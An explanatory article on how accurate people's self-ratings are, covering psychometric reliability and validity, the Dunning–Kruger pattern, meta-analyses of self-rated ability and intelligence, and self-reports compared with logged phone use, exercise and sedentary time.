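# How accurate are self-ratings? Questionnaire validity, the Dunning–Kruger effect and informant reports

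## What self-ratings measure and how their accuracy is judged

A self-rating, or self-report, is a person's own answer to a question about their ability, personality, feelings or behaviour. Psychologists rely heavily on self-ratings because they cost little to collect and people know things about their own lives that nobody else does. But people also forget, flatter themselves, misread questions and sometimes lack the knowledge to judge. Researchers therefore check self-ratings against an outside measure, called the criterion, such as test scores, phone logs, job records or the ratings of informants (friends, relatives or colleagues who answer the same questions about the person).

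Whether self-ratings are accurate depends partly on how accuracy is defined. A set of ratings can rank people correctly even if every rating is too high. It can also be correct on average but wrong for nearly every individual.

### From answers to a score

A psychometric questionnaire is a fixed set of short statements or questions, known as items, whose answers a researcher combines into one number. A typical one is the questionnaire that Soto and John present in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*. Its 60 items cover five broad personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality and open-mindedness. Each item completes the phrase "I am someone who...", and people answer with a number from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Two of the twelve conscientiousness items are:

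- Keeps things neat and tidy
- Tends to be disorganized

Agreement with the first item indicates higher conscientiousness and agreement with the second indicates lower, so the researcher subtracts the second answer from 6. Someone who answers 4 to the first item and 2 to the second therefore scores 4 on both. The scale score is the sum or the average of all twelve adjusted answers; both rank people in the same order. In an internet sample of 1,000 people, the average conscientiousness score was 3.43.

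Half of the twelve items are reverse-scored because some people tend to agree with any statement. A person who answers 4 to everything scores 4 on an item about tidiness and 2 on one about disorganization, and averages 3 overall, the neutral midpoint. If agreeing always raised the score, that person would look conscientious.

A questionnaire asks twelve questions instead of one because accidents affect any single answer. A word may strike the person oddly, or they may have just left a messy kitchen. If these accidents are random, they raise some answers and lower others, so they largely cancel in the total. The tutorial *Scale validation in applied health research* points out that this reasoning treats every item as a fresh repeat of the same measurement. That is never quite true, because nobody returns to their original state after each answer.

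Self-ratings of ability, behaviour and personality differ in how well they can be checked. In *Prevalence of Dunning-Kruger effect in first semester medical students*, students graded their own performance in an oral anatomy exam before the results came out. The self-rating and the real grade are on the same scale, so subtracting one from the other gives the size and direction of each student's error. A question about behaviour, such as how many hours someone used their phone last week, also has a true answer in definite units, but answering it requires remembering and counting rather than judging quality. A personality item such as "Keeps things neat and tidy" has no units, and two equally tidy people may answer 3 and 4 because one of them grew up in a spotless house. Personality scores mostly show who has more of a trait than whom, so it is hard to say what it would mean for a score of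 3.43 to be half a point too high.

Some ability questions ask people for a rank, such as a percentile, instead of a score. A person at the 70th percentile of a group did better than 70 percent of it. Researchers also often divide a group into quartiles, four equal parts ordered from lowest-scoring to highest. The true percentiles of everyone in a group must average about 50, so if members place themselves at the 65th on average, researchers can tell without any test results that the group as a whole has overrated itself.

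### Noise and bias

Suppose three people have true scores of 40, 50 and 60 on a test and rate themselves at 55, 65 and 75. Their ratings are in the right order with the right gaps between them, but each is 15 points too high. Systematic error like this, which pushes ratings in one direction, is called bias. If they had instead rated themselves at 50, 40 and 60, the errors would be +10, −10 and 0. These average to zero, but the first two people are now in the wrong order. Random error like this, which scatters ratings around the truth in both directions, is called noise.

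| | True score | Biased ratings | Noisy ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 40 | 55 | 50 |
| Second person | 50 | 65 | 40 |
| Third person | 60 | 75 | 60 |
| Average error | | +15 | 0 |
| Correlation with true score | | 1.00 | .50 |

The last row gives the correlation coefficient, written r, which is the most common statistic in this field. It runs from −1 to 1. At 1, the points on a graph of one measure against the other all lie on a rising straight line. At −1 they lie on a falling one, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation. Adding 15 points to everybody's rating shifts every point on the graph by the same amount and leaves r unchanged, so r reflects noise but not this sort of bias.

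The kind of error that matters depends on how the self-rating is used. An employer choosing the five most organized of fifty applicants can ignore a bias that all fifty share, because it doesn't change their ranking. But a trainee surgeon deciding whether to operate unsupervised needs to judge their own skill level accurately. Agreement between the level a person claims and the level they reach is called calibration.

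Bias can also vary with skill. If the three people had rated themselves at 55, 60 and 65, the correlation would still be perfect, but the errors would be 15, 10 and 5 points. These errors follow the Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which low scorers overestimate themselves more than high scorers do.

Medicine had the same problem with correlations. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, compared two devices for measuring how fast a person can breathe out. Across 17 people, the devices' readings correlated at .94, and one device read only about 2 litres a minute higher than the other on average. But the devices were not interchangeable, because their readings for any one person could differ by nearly 80 litres a minute in either direction, when most readings lay between 390 and 660.

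Their data show another problem with correlations, which grow when the people in a sample differ more from each other. The correlation was .88 among people with readings under 500, .90 among those with higher readings, and .94 in the whole group. A study of self-ratings inside one medical school, where every student has passed the same selection, will therefore tend to find a lower correlation than the same question would in the general population, even if the students know themselves as well as anyone else.

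### Reliability and what noise does to a correlation

Reliability is how far a measure gives the same result when a researcher repeats it, from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). The theory behind it treats every observed score as a true score plus an error. In its simplest form, reliability is the share of the differences between people that comes from their true scores:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

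If true scores have a variance (the standard measure of spread) of 100 and errors a variance of 25, reliability is 100 ÷ 125, or .80. Give the same test to a more uniform group, with a true variance of only 25, and reliability drops to .50 although the test is no worse. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) stress this point in *The reliability paradox* and describe reliability as the extent to which a measure consistently ranks individuals. The most direct way to estimate it is to ask the same people twice. When 110 students filled in the BFI-2 again after eight weeks, their two conscientiousness scores correlated at .83. That is good reliability, but it doesn't show that the ratings are accurate, because someone who rates themselves 15 points too high both times is perfectly consistent.

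Validity is how well a measure captures what its makers intend it to capture, and the usual evidence for it is a correlation with a criterion. Noise in either measure shrinks that correlation, an effect known as attenuation. If the errors are random and unrelated to each other, the amount of shrinkage follows a formula:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of rating × reliability of criterion)

If the true correlation is .50, the self-rating has a reliability of .80 and the criterion has a reliability of .50, the expected observed correlation is .50 × √(.80 × .50), or about .32. Much of the drop from .50 to .32 comes from the unreliable criterion, so the observed correlation understates how well people know themselves. Even if the true correlation were 1, the expected observed correlation would be only about .63.

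The idea goes back to Charles Spearman, who published it in 1904. As Revelle (2014) recounts in *Charles Spearman*, earlier studies had found no link between simple laboratory measures and ratings of intelligence, and Spearman argued that the low correlations reflected the quality of the measurement more than the underlying relationship. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* reports the same effect in modern data. When researchers kept only part of each person's results, reliability fell and the correlations between tasks came out too low on average.

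In theory, dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities undoes the shrinkage. In practice the correction is imprecise, because the reliabilities are themselves estimates. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, the true correlation was .80 and the corrected values ranged from .38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, adds that the correction does not improve the measures. It helps a researcher tell whether a correlation is low because of measurement error or because the two things are weakly related.

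The condition about unrelated errors matters a lot for self-ratings because two questionnaires can share a bias. If some people agree with everything, and agreeing with most items on either questionnaire raises the score, those people will get inflated scores on both, and the correlation between the two will be too high.

Noise also causes regression to the mean. When two measures correlate imperfectly, people who are extreme on one are on average less extreme on the other. The students with the best marks in an exam owe them partly to ability and partly to luck. On average that luck doesn't carry over to a second exam, so as a group they score closer to the middle even though nobody has forgotten anything. Likewise, the top scorers on the second exam did less well, on average, on the first. The same happens if the second measure is a self-rating. People with the lowest test scores will,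 as a group, rate themselves nearer the middle than their scores are, even if nobody in the population is inclined to flatter themselves. How much of the Dunning–Kruger pattern arises this way has long been disputed.

### Why items that agree with each other prove little

Asking people twice is expensive, so most studies estimate reliability from one sitting. They measure internal consistency, the extent to which people who score high on one item of a scale also score high on the others. The usual index is Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of items and with how strongly they correlate. Papers often cite a high alpha as a sign that a questionnaire is sound.

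The psychologist Andrew Maul tested whether a high alpha is good evidence that a questionnaire measures something, in experiments described by Arias et al. (2020) in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*. Maul took a real questionnaire about whether people can change their intelligence and replaced the word "intelligence" with "gavagai", which means nothing. Alpha was .91. He then used items made of pseudo-Latin filler text, and later items with no text at all, just a number and a place to answer. Alpha was .96 both times.

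To find out why, Arias et al. gave the gavagai items to 610 people and asked whether they had attached a meaning to the word. Of these, 81.3 percent had, and they could answer eight nearly identical questions consistently by using their own definitions. A second study gave 548 people items with invented adjectives such as "cethonit", for which private definitions were a less likely explanation of consistent answers. Respondents fell into three groups: those who stayed around the middle of the answer scale, those who disagreed throughout, and those who answered more or less at random. A mixture of habits like these can produce a high alpha because someone who ticks the same box every time is very consistent.

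Ordinary scales have a milder form of the problem seen with nonsense words. Soto and John note that narrowing a scale raises its internal consistency. In their internet sample, the twelve conscientiousness items reached an alpha of .88, and the four about order and tidiness reached .85 alone. A researcher could drop the other eight items with almost no loss in alpha, but the scale would no longer measure whether people finish their work or keep their promises. A high alpha shows that people's answers to the items are consistent with one another, so a researcher who wants to know whether the answers are true has to compare them with something outside the questionnaire.

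### No perfect criterion

Any measure used to check a self-rating has its own noise and bias. An oral anatomy exam samples a few topics on one day, and a different examiner might have given a different grade. A phone log misses time spent on a tablet. An informant sees only part of a person's life, and one who is fond of the person may share their flattering view of themselves. A supervisor's rating of job performance is also an opinion.

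Laboratory tasks can be less repeatable than questionnaires, even though they look more objective. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, and the score is the extra time this takes. *Low and Variable Correlation Between Reaction Time Costs and Accuracy Costs* reports reliabilities between .46 and .66 over three weeks for this score and a similar one, well below the .83 of the BFI-2 conscientiousness scale over eight weeks. When a self-rating of self-control correlates weakly with such a task, the reason may lie more in the task than in the self-rating.

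Even a perfectly repeatable criterion may measure something slightly different from what people have in mind when they rate themselves. Someone rating their own intelligence may be thinking of how they handle their job and arguments, while the test consists of twenty minutes of puzzles. The attenuation formula corrects only for noise, so this mismatch remains. When a trait has no accepted criterion, psychologists instead assess construct validity by testing a set of predictions about what the scale should and should not correlate with.

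Bias is even harder to judge, because if students claim 15 points more than they score, the gap could mean either that they are overconfident or that the exam was harsh. Bland and Altman faced the same problem when comparing breathing devices, neither of which was certain to be correct. They observed that if the established method is the noisier of the two, even a perfect new one will not agree with it. Similarly, a student who judged their own knowledge of anatomy correctly would appear to have misjudged it if the examiner marked erratically.

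## Self-ratings of ability compared with test scores

The most direct way to check self-rated ability is to test the same people and correlate the two sets of scores. Psychologists have done this since at least 1915, and their results vary widely. In a 1974 study by Bailey and Bailey, self-rated intelligence correlated with an intelligence test at .85 in one group of 42 women and at .04 in another group of 43. Small groups explain part of this variation, because with about forty people a true correlation of .30 can easily come out anywhere from 0 to .55 by chance.

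Researchers pool many studies in a meta-analysis. They decide which kinds of study qualify, search for all of them, and average the correlations between self-ratings and test scores, usually giving more weight to larger studies. They can then group the studies by the skill tested or the wording of the question to see whether the correlation changes. A feature that changes it is called a moderator.

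### The overall correlation

In 1982, Paul Mabe and Stephen West gathered 267 correlations between self-ratings of ability and measures of performance from 55 studies, covering abilities as different as athletics, clerical work and management. The average was .29. In the same year, Hansford and Hattie averaged 1,136 correlations from research on education and got .21.

Many later meta-analyses covered one field each, such as memory or sport. Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 old and new meta-analyses in a metasynthesis. To be included, a meta-analysis had to have participants with an average age above 13 and compare their ratings of their own ability at particular kinds of task with an outside criterion, such as a test, a grade or a supervisor's judgement. The unweighted mean of the 22 correlations, one from each meta-analysis, was .29.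 All were positive, and all but one lay between .09 and .39. Without the exception, a .63 for language skills, the mean is .28.

A plain mean gives a meta-analysis of 1,122 people the same weight as one of 125,308. Weighting the 22 results by number of participants changes the mean only slightly, to about .32. A bigger concern is that ten of the meta-analyses shared some of their samples with others, so the 22 results are not all independent.

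They also differ in what they count as a self-rating. Some used direct questions, such as "How good are you at math?" Others measured self-efficacy, or confidence in succeeding at a task, with questions like "Will you perform well on this math test?" Confident people may try harder, so a correlation between self-efficacy and results could partly reflect the effect of confidence on performance. But the average correlation was almost the same for both, .30 for self-efficacy and .29 for direct ratings of skill.

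In other studies, people estimate their performance on one particular task. Hubka's master's thesis at the University of Sydney, *The Capability to Align Estimated Performance with Actual Performance* (2015), is a meta-analysis of such studies. Its abstract gives a correlation of .32 between estimated and actual performance, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from .29 to .35. Meta-analyses over three decades have repeatedly found correlations of about .3, despite using different studies and definitions.

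### What a correlation of .29 means

Suppose that self-ratings and test scores each follow a bell curve and that together they form what statisticians call a bivariate normal distribution. A short formula then turns r into a probability, with the angle in radians:

chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

With a correlation of .29 between self-ratings and test scores, someone whose self-rating is in the upper half of the group has a 59 percent chance of scoring in the upper half on the test, compared with 50 percent by chance. Similarly, if a researcher picks two people at random, the one with the higher self-rating will have the higher score about 59 percent of the time.

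The upper half here means the upper half of the self-ratings, not everyone who claims to be above average. In many groups most people make that claim, and a listener then learns even less from it.

The same correlation is more useful for selecting groups than for judging individuals. If a researcher takes 1,000 volunteers and keeps the 500 with the highest self-ratings, about 297 of them will be in the top half on the test, compared with about 250 under random selection. Selecting by self-rating takes little effort, but about 203 of the 500 will still be in the bottom half.

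Self-ratings predict an individual's IQ score poorly. IQ tests have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 15. At a correlation of .29, someone whose self-rating is one standard deviation above average should score about 104. In *How Smart Do You Think You Are?*, Freund and Kasten (2011) calculated that such predictions have a typical error of 14.16 points at a correlation of .33, the average in their meta-analysis of self-rated intelligence. Guessing 100 for everybody would give a typical error of 15 points, while a good intelligence test with a reliability of .90 has a typical error of 4.74.

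Freund and Kasten note that correlations between a psychological measure and a criterion seldom exceed .50, so .33 is respectable for the field. They also point out that the typical error shrinks slowly as the correlation rises. Even a correlation of .80 would leave a typical error of 9 points.

All these figures concern ranking, because r is unaffected by any bias that everyone shares. Patzl and colleagues, discussed below, cite a 2022 study by Reilly and colleagues in which women underestimated their IQ, with a gap of more than six points, but the correlation was no lower for women than for men. Likewise, Hubka's correlation of .32 came from studies in which the lowest-scoring quarter heavily overestimated themselves.

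### Which abilities people judge best

The table shows the averages that Zell and Krizan report for each field, with the chance that the formula gives for each.

| Field | Meta-analyses | Mean r | Chance that someone in the upper half of self-ratings scores in the upper half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language competence | 1 | .63 | 72% |
| Academic ability | 7 | .33 | 61% |
| Intellectual ability | 1 | .33 | 61% |
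| Sports ability | 2 | .31 | 60% |
| Vocational skills | 6 | .26 | 58% |
| Medical skills | 1 | .22 | 57% |
| Memory | 1 | .15 | 55% |
| Nonverbal skills | 1 | .09 | 53% |

The remaining two meta-analyses covered self-rated knowledge (.27) and a mixture of abilities (.29).

Zell and Krizan attribute the high accuracy of self-ratings in language and the low accuracy in nonverbal skill to feedback. People learning a language constantly find out whether others understand them, and a word is either right or wrong. Nonverbal skill includes judging from someone's eyes or posture whether they are lying, and people rarely learn whether they judged correctly, so they may never notice that they are bad at it. The explanation is plausible, but studies in different fields also measure ability differently. Language studies mostly use objective tests, while many studies of job skills rely on supervisors'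 opinions, which add noise.

The figure for language is also probably too high. It comes from a 1998 meta-analysis by Steven Ross with 2,492 participants. Li and Zhang (2021), in *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment*, pooled 67 studies with more than 68,500 participants and found a correlation of .47, which is still well above the usual .3 and corresponds to a 65 percent chance in the formula.

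Li and Zhang also found that the correlation depended on whether the questionnaire gave people criteria for judging themselves and in what form, whether they had been trained in self-assessment, and the questionnaire's length and reliability. It didn't depend significantly on which language skill people rated, or on whether they rated themselves before or after the test. The questionnaires may therefore explain much of the advantage of language self-ratings. Asking whether someone can follow a radio news bulletin, for example, gets a fairly definite answer, unlike asking how good their French is.

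### Self-rated intelligence

The most thorough meta-analyses cover self-ratings of intelligence, partly because standardized tests provide an unusually good criterion. Freund and Kasten included only studies that compared a direct self-estimate with such a test, excluding those that used grades or the opinions of teachers and parents. They found 154 correlations in 41 studies, ranging from −.25 to .85, with an average of .33. In 1982, Mabe and West had found an average of .34 from only 12 correlations.

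The largest update, *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Patzl, Oberleiter and Pietschnig, 2024), combined 278 correlations from 115 separate samples, totalling 36,833 people. It found an overall correlation of .30 between self-rated intelligence and test scores, with a confidence interval from .27 to .33. Many studies report several correlations for the same people, such as one for verbal and one for numerical ability, and treating these as independent would overstate the evidence. The paper therefore used a three-level model, which separates chance differences in who took part, differences between results within one study, and differences between studies. Chance accounted for only about 15 percent of the variation, so there is no single true correlation between self-rated intelligence and test scores, and .30 is an average of correlations that vary widely.

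Journals may prefer strong results, which would inflate the average correlation. If no studies were missing, the results of small studies should scatter evenly around the mean. Here they leaned towards high correlations, and a standard method added 21 hypothetical weak results to fill the apparent gaps. Patzl and colleagues ran nine checks of this kind, and three gave signs of selective publication. Correcting for it changed the average by less than 20 percent, so even a pessimistic estimate should be no lower than about .24.

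Other choices, such as which samples to include and how to weight them, could also affect the average correlation. The team recalculated it for 4,980 combinations of choices. It was positive and statistically significant in 96 percent of them, and half of the averages fell between .26 and .38. A doubtful choice in the analysis is therefore unlikely to explain the moderate correlation.

Individual studies still disagree. Furnham and Semmelink (2026), in *Self-assessed intelligence is a self-esteem variable, not a test proxy measure*, found no relationship between self-estimated and tested IQ, although the self-estimates were related to many personality traits. One null result is not surprising, since 6 percent of the 278 pooled correlations were not positive either, and it hardly changes the average. The link with personality deserves more attention, because a correlation of .30 means that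 test scores account for only 9 percent of the variance in self-ratings, and traits such as self-esteem could account for some of the rest.

### What raises the correlation

Zell and Krizan looked for moderators using whichever of the 22 meta-analyses reported the necessary comparisons. They compared averages without significance tests, and some comparisons included only two meta-analyses, so the small differences may be due to chance.

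| Comparison | Meta-analyses | Mean r |
|---|---|---|
| Specific skill / general ability | 7 | .28 / .18 |
| Rating after / before the test | 4 | .29 / .27 |
| Familiar / unfamiliar task | 2 | .32 / .26 |
| Task of low / medium / high complexity | 2 | .32 / .21 / .20 |

Self-ratings tend to match test scores better when the questions are specific. A basketball player's rating of their free-throw shooting should match their free-throw record better than their rating of their general athleticism would, because the question and the test concern the same skill. People can also define general abilities in ways that flatter them. A good swimmer who cannot catch a ball may think of athleticism as mostly swimming.

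For intelligence, though, asking about a specific ability only sometimes makes self-ratings more accurate. Patzl and colleagues found that self-ratings correlated with test scores at .43 for numerical ability, .31 for general intelligence, .31 for verbal ability and .25 for spatial ability. Feedback is again the likely reason people judge their numerical ability better than their spatial ability. Someone who splits a restaurant bill soon finds out whether they got it right, but few people ever learn how well they can rotate a shape in their head. School marks in mathematics probably help too.

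#### Naming the comparison group

Mabe and West had already recommended asking people to compare themselves with a clearly described group. Someone who calls their intelligence "high" may mean high compared with their colleagues, their family or their own ability to draw. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Is there a correlation between self-estimated IQ and measured IQ?*, avoided this problem by asking people how many of 100 random people of their own country, age and gender they would beat on an IQ test. The answer is a percentile, which can be converted directly into an IQ estimate.

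The evidence that naming a comparison group makes self-ratings more accurate is weaker than it first looked. In Freund and Kasten's analysis, self-ratings correlated more strongly with test scores when the question named a group than when it offered only labels like "good" and "bad". The difference was .14, with a confidence interval from .01 to .26. Sixteen of their 43 correlations with a named group came from a single study of 210 people by Westbrook and colleagues, and these averaged .54. Patzl and colleagues had more data and at first found a similar difference, with correlations of .35 for a named group and .25 for plain labels. When they accounted for the ability tested and the type of sample, the difference shrank to .06, which could be due to chance. Naming the group makes answers easier to interpret and takes no extra effort, but it is uncertain whether it also makes people rank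 themselves more accurately.

#### Rating before or after the test

The meta-analyses mostly do not clearly show that people rate their ability more accurately after a test than before it, although taking it should teach them something about their ability. Zell and Krizan found a correlation between self-ratings and scores of .29 after the test and .27 before, Freund and Kasten found no statistically significant difference, and in the Vienna analysis the effect of order disappeared once the model included the other moderators.

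Zell and Krizan suggest that people interpret how a test went based on the opinion they already have of their ability, so taking the test confirms that opinion. In earlier experiments, people with a low opinion of their ability found a task harder than people with a high opinion who did equally well on it.

In Hubka's own experiments, timing did affect people's estimates of their performance on a particular task. People raised their estimates after the Stroop task and lowered them after the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs. If everyone's estimate shifts by the same amount, the average estimate changes but the correlation with test scores does not, so the two sets of findings can both be right.

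### How much of the inaccuracy comes from the measurements

One could argue that the .3 correlation between self-ratings and test scores understates how well people know their own abilities, because the tests are noisy, the samples are too narrow, and the questions are vague.

Measurement noise is the easiest to quantify because the attenuation formula corrects for it. Ten of the meta-analyses in Zell and Krizan's collection reported averages with and without this correction, which raised the mean correlation from .27 to .35. *You (don't) know best what you can do* (Patzl, 2021), an earlier version of the Vienna analysis with 242 correlations, reported a correlation for intelligence of .31 before correction and .39 after it. With that increase, the estimated chance that a self-rating places someone in the correct half of the distribution rises from 60 to 63 percent.

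The corrected figure relies on estimates, because many studies don't report the reliability of their measures. In the published version, the team estimated 178 of the 278 reliabilities for self-ratings and 131 of those for tests. Most studies measured self-rated intelligence with one question, and internal consistency can't be calculated for a single question.

Even so, noise cannot plausibly account for most of the gap. Suppose the true correlation between self-rated and tested intelligence were .80. For noise to reduce it to .31, the product of the two reliabilities would have to be about .15. With a test reliability of .90, the self-rating would need a reliability of only .17, meaning that people would give almost unrelated answers when asked again. But earlier studies found that people's estimates of their own intelligence stay fairly stable over time. Li and Zhang's results on language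 also support this conclusion. The correlation depended on the reliability of the self-rating questionnaire, but not significantly on the reliability of the language tests.

Noisy measures of performance matter more outside the laboratory. Zell and Krizan found an average correlation of .30 between self-ratings and performance in meta-analyses that used only objective measures, and .22 in those that used only other people's judgements, such as supervisors' ratings.

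Narrow samples cannot explain why the average correlation between self-rated and measured intelligence is so low, because studies of the general population have not found higher correlations than studies of students. Many participants are university students, who differ less in intelligence than the population does. If students' IQs had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 15, the standard correction would raise a correlation of .33 among students to about .46 in the whole population. Freund and Kasten therefore expected higher correlations outside universities, but they found no significant difference. Patzl and colleagues found a higher correlation among students (.33) than in the general population (.25), and the difference remained when they allowed for the other moderators. They attribute it to students' greater experience of tests, which gives them a better idea of where they stand.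 Narrow samples may still lower the correlation among students.

The objection about vague questions has the most support. Specific skills, explicit criteria and longer questionnaires are all associated with higher correlations, and a researcher can arrange all three. The two meta-analyses of intelligence allow a rough estimate of the gain. In Freund and Kasten's model, a general question with plain labels starts at .26. Asking about numerical ability adds .16 and naming a comparison group adds .14, for a total of .56. The Vienna model starts at .31 for students and adds .18 for numerical ability, for a total of .49, or .55 with the doubtful .06 for a named group. Good questions about a familiar skill can therefore bring the correlation to about .50, where the formula gives a chance of two in three.

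## Questionnaire answers compared with recorded behaviour

Phones and wearable sensors record what people do, so researchers can check self-reports of behaviour closely. These self-reports correlate with the records only slightly more strongly than the .3 typical of self-rated ability, even though a question about how long someone used their phone has a definite answer and people ought to answer it more accurately than a question about their intelligence.

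### Phones and social media

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) reviewed studies that both asked people how much they used digital media and logged their use. The search returned 12,132 results, of which 47 papers and datasets were kept, mostly about phones. Participants estimated how long or how often they used a device, and the logs came from sources such as tracking apps, the phone's own screen-time counter or the network provider.

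Across 44 studies with 52,007 participants, reported and logged media use correlated at .38, with a confidence interval from .33 to .42. By the formula used above for ability, someone in the upper half of reported use has about a 62 percent chance of being in the upper half of logged use. This figure is approximate because media use rarely follows a bell curve. Questionnaires about "problematic" use correlated with the logs at only .25, which gives little support for using them to draw conclusions about how much people use media, as researchers often do.

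Parry and colleagues also compared average self-reported use with average logged use, using 49 comparisons from 30 studies. The average self-report was more than 5 percent too high in 23 comparisons, more than 5 percent too low in another 23, and within 5 percent of the log in only three. Overall, people reported 1.21 times their logged use, but the confidence interval ran from 0.94 to 1.54, so the data don't show that people generally overestimate or underestimate their use.

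The figure of three in 49 counts the averages of whole studies, so it doesn't show how many individuals guessed well. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* misleadingly gives it as fewer than 10 percent of self-reports falling within 5 percent of the logged time, and the discussion in the original paper has similar wording.

In one unusual study in the collection, 45 participants reported an average of 73 minutes of use, about eighteen times the 4 minutes recorded in their logs. The two measures still correlated at .87, so the self-reports ranked participants fairly accurately by how much they used the device.

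The correlations varied much more between studies than chance would produce, and the team could not explain why. They did not differ significantly by whether people estimated time or frequency, whether the study concerned phones or social media, or how the researchers logged the behaviour. Only six of the 66 correlations came from multi-question scales, too few to show whether longer questionnaires help here as they do with language skills.

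Later work suggests that the accuracy of self-reports depends on the period people have to remember. In *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, a tracking app recorded an average of 1.64 hours of social media use among 495 adolescents. When asked after the tracking, they reported an average of 1.63 hours, but their reports for the past year averaged 1.44. The group averages were close after the tracking, but individual adolescents' reports may have been less accurate.

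Logs of behaviour are sometimes incomplete. *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use* describes an early study by Junco in which 49 students reported 145 minutes a day on Facebook, while software on their computers recorded 26. The software didn't cover their phones, so phone use may explain some of the difference.

Errors in reported screen time matter most when they correlate with whatever a researcher wants to explain. Parry and colleagues cite a study in which the size of people's errors depended on their well-being. If unhappy people overestimate their screen time, reported screen time will correlate with unhappiness even if unhappy people use their phones no more than others. This may have affected research on screens and mental health. The paper on students' stress and mood notes that studies linking heavier screen time to lower well-being have typically relied on self-reports,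 and that studies using logs more often find weak correlations or none.

The adolescent study gives partial support. Scores on a questionnaire about social media addiction were more strongly linked to self-reported use than to logged use (standardized regression coefficients, which resemble correlations, of .15 and .06). Only the past-year self-report was linked to internalizing symptoms, such as anxiety and low mood, and that link was tiny (.05). Links with externalizing symptoms, such as aggression, were nearly equal for self-reports (.06) and the log (.07).

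### Exercise and sitting

Most national surveys measure exercise by asking people how much they do. To check the answers, researchers usually have people wear an accelerometer, a small motion sensor, for several days. Prince, Adamo and colleagues (2008), in *A comparison of direct versus self-report measures for assessing physical activity*, collected studies of adults that had used both methods. Across the 148 studies that reported correlations, the mean was .37, almost the same as for phone use, but individual correlations ranged from −.71 to above .95.

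Seventy-four studies, many of them already included above, gave both measures in the same units, so Prince and colleagues could compare amounts. Compared with accelerometers, self-reports were on average 44 percent too high in studies of men and 138 percent too high in studies of women. One of the 60 comparisons for women had self-reports 4,024 percent above the accelerometer, and leaving it out reduces the women's average to about 72 percent. These averages are unweighted because most studies left out the statistics needed to pool the results properly.

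Whether self-reports appeared too high or too low also depended on the measure they were compared with. Some studies used doubly labelled water, a drink containing rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen. Researchers estimate how much energy a person burns from how quickly these leave the body. In studies of men and women together, self-reports were 9 percent lower than this measure. But the method captures all the energy a body uses, including at rest and in digesting food, so it overstates physical activity unless researchers correct for this. Accelerometers understate activity because they miss swimming and most arm movements, so a person who accurately reports swimming every day will appear to be exaggerating.

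*Validity and Reliability of International Physical Activity Questionnaires for Adults* (Sember, Meh and colleagues, 2020) is a meta-analysis of the three questionnaires that European health surveys use most. It covers 20 studies, with 5,997 participants, that tested them in European Union countries. Answers about time spent in moderate-to-vigorous activity correlated with device measurements at .41. When people filled in the same questionnaire again, their two answers correlated at .74, and correlations between different questionnaires were as high as .72.

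These figures suggest that people mostly repeat the same errors rather than make random ones. For example, someone who counts a gentle stroll as exercise will probably do so every time and on every questionnaire. If people's reports were accurate apart from random error, a questionnaire with a reliability of .74 would correlate at about .86 with a perfect accelerometer. To bring the correlation down to .41, the accelerometer would need a reliability of only about .23, and accelerometers are generally more reliable than questionnaires.

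Some of these errors may come from how the questions define effort. Activity questionnaires usually describe intensity by its effect on the body, and a walk that leaves an unfit person out of breath may be easy for a fit one, though an accelerometer records similar movement for both. Meh, Sember and colleagues (2023), in *The dilemma of physical activity questionnaires*, divided 179 adults into three fitness groups and had them wear an accelerometer for a week. Fitter people over-reported less. The less fit participants may have answered honestly, as they understood the question. More recent questions have not been much more accurate. *Development and Validation Study of a Screening Questionnaire* reports correlations of .29 to .41 between accelerometers and the questions in national surveys.

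People tend to underreport the time they spend sitting. Prince, Cardilli and colleagues (2020), in *A comparison of self-reported and device measured sedentary behaviour in adults*, pooled 123 studies with 55,199 participants, who on average reported 105 minutes a day less sedentary time than devices recorded. The average correlation between self-reports and device measurements was .32. Single questions performed worst. Longer questionnaires and diaries showed no significant average bias compared with inclinometers, sensors worn on the thigh that detect whether someone is sitting. But individual answers still contained a lot of error. Differences within individual studies reached six hours a day, and about half of these longer measures gave figures that were too high and half too low.

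### Laboratory tasks and the questionnaires that share their names

Personality traits such as self-control aren't recorded automatically, so psychologists often compare questionnaires about them with behaviour in a laboratory task. These correlations are much lower than those for exercise or phone use. In *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020) cite large studies and meta-analyses of self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference and creativity that found average correlations between 0 and .20. They offer two explanations for these weak correlations.

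Many tasks are unreliable measures of individuals because they were designed for a different purpose. Experimental psychologists designed the Stroop task to show that conflicting words slow people down, and a good task for that purpose slows almost everyone by a similar amount. But when people's true scores vary little, reliability is low and the task ranks people poorly. Hedge and colleagues named this the reliability paradox.

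Suppose two versions of a task both slow people by 80 milliseconds on average and have the same amount of random error. They differ only in how much the true slowing varies from person to person.

| | People vary little | People vary a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Average slowing | 80 ms | 80 ms |
| Standard deviation of true slowing | 10 ms | 40 ms |
| Standard deviation of error | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Size of group effect (average ÷ observed spread) | 3.6 | 1.8 |
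| Reliability for ranking people | .20 | .80 |

An experimenter would prefer the first version because its group effect is twice as large. But even if its true correlation with a questionnaire of reliability .80 were perfect, the attenuation formula would give an observed correlation of only .40. Dang and colleagues point out that running many more trials helps a lot by reducing random error, but researchers rarely do it.

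Their second explanation is that tasks and questionnaires measure different things. In a task, people face an unusual situation with strict rules and are asked to do their best, so it tends to measure peak performance. A questionnaire asks how people usually behave, which also depends on whether they want to make the effort. Someone may be able to concentrate well for ten minutes in a laboratory and still put off their tax return until the last night every year.

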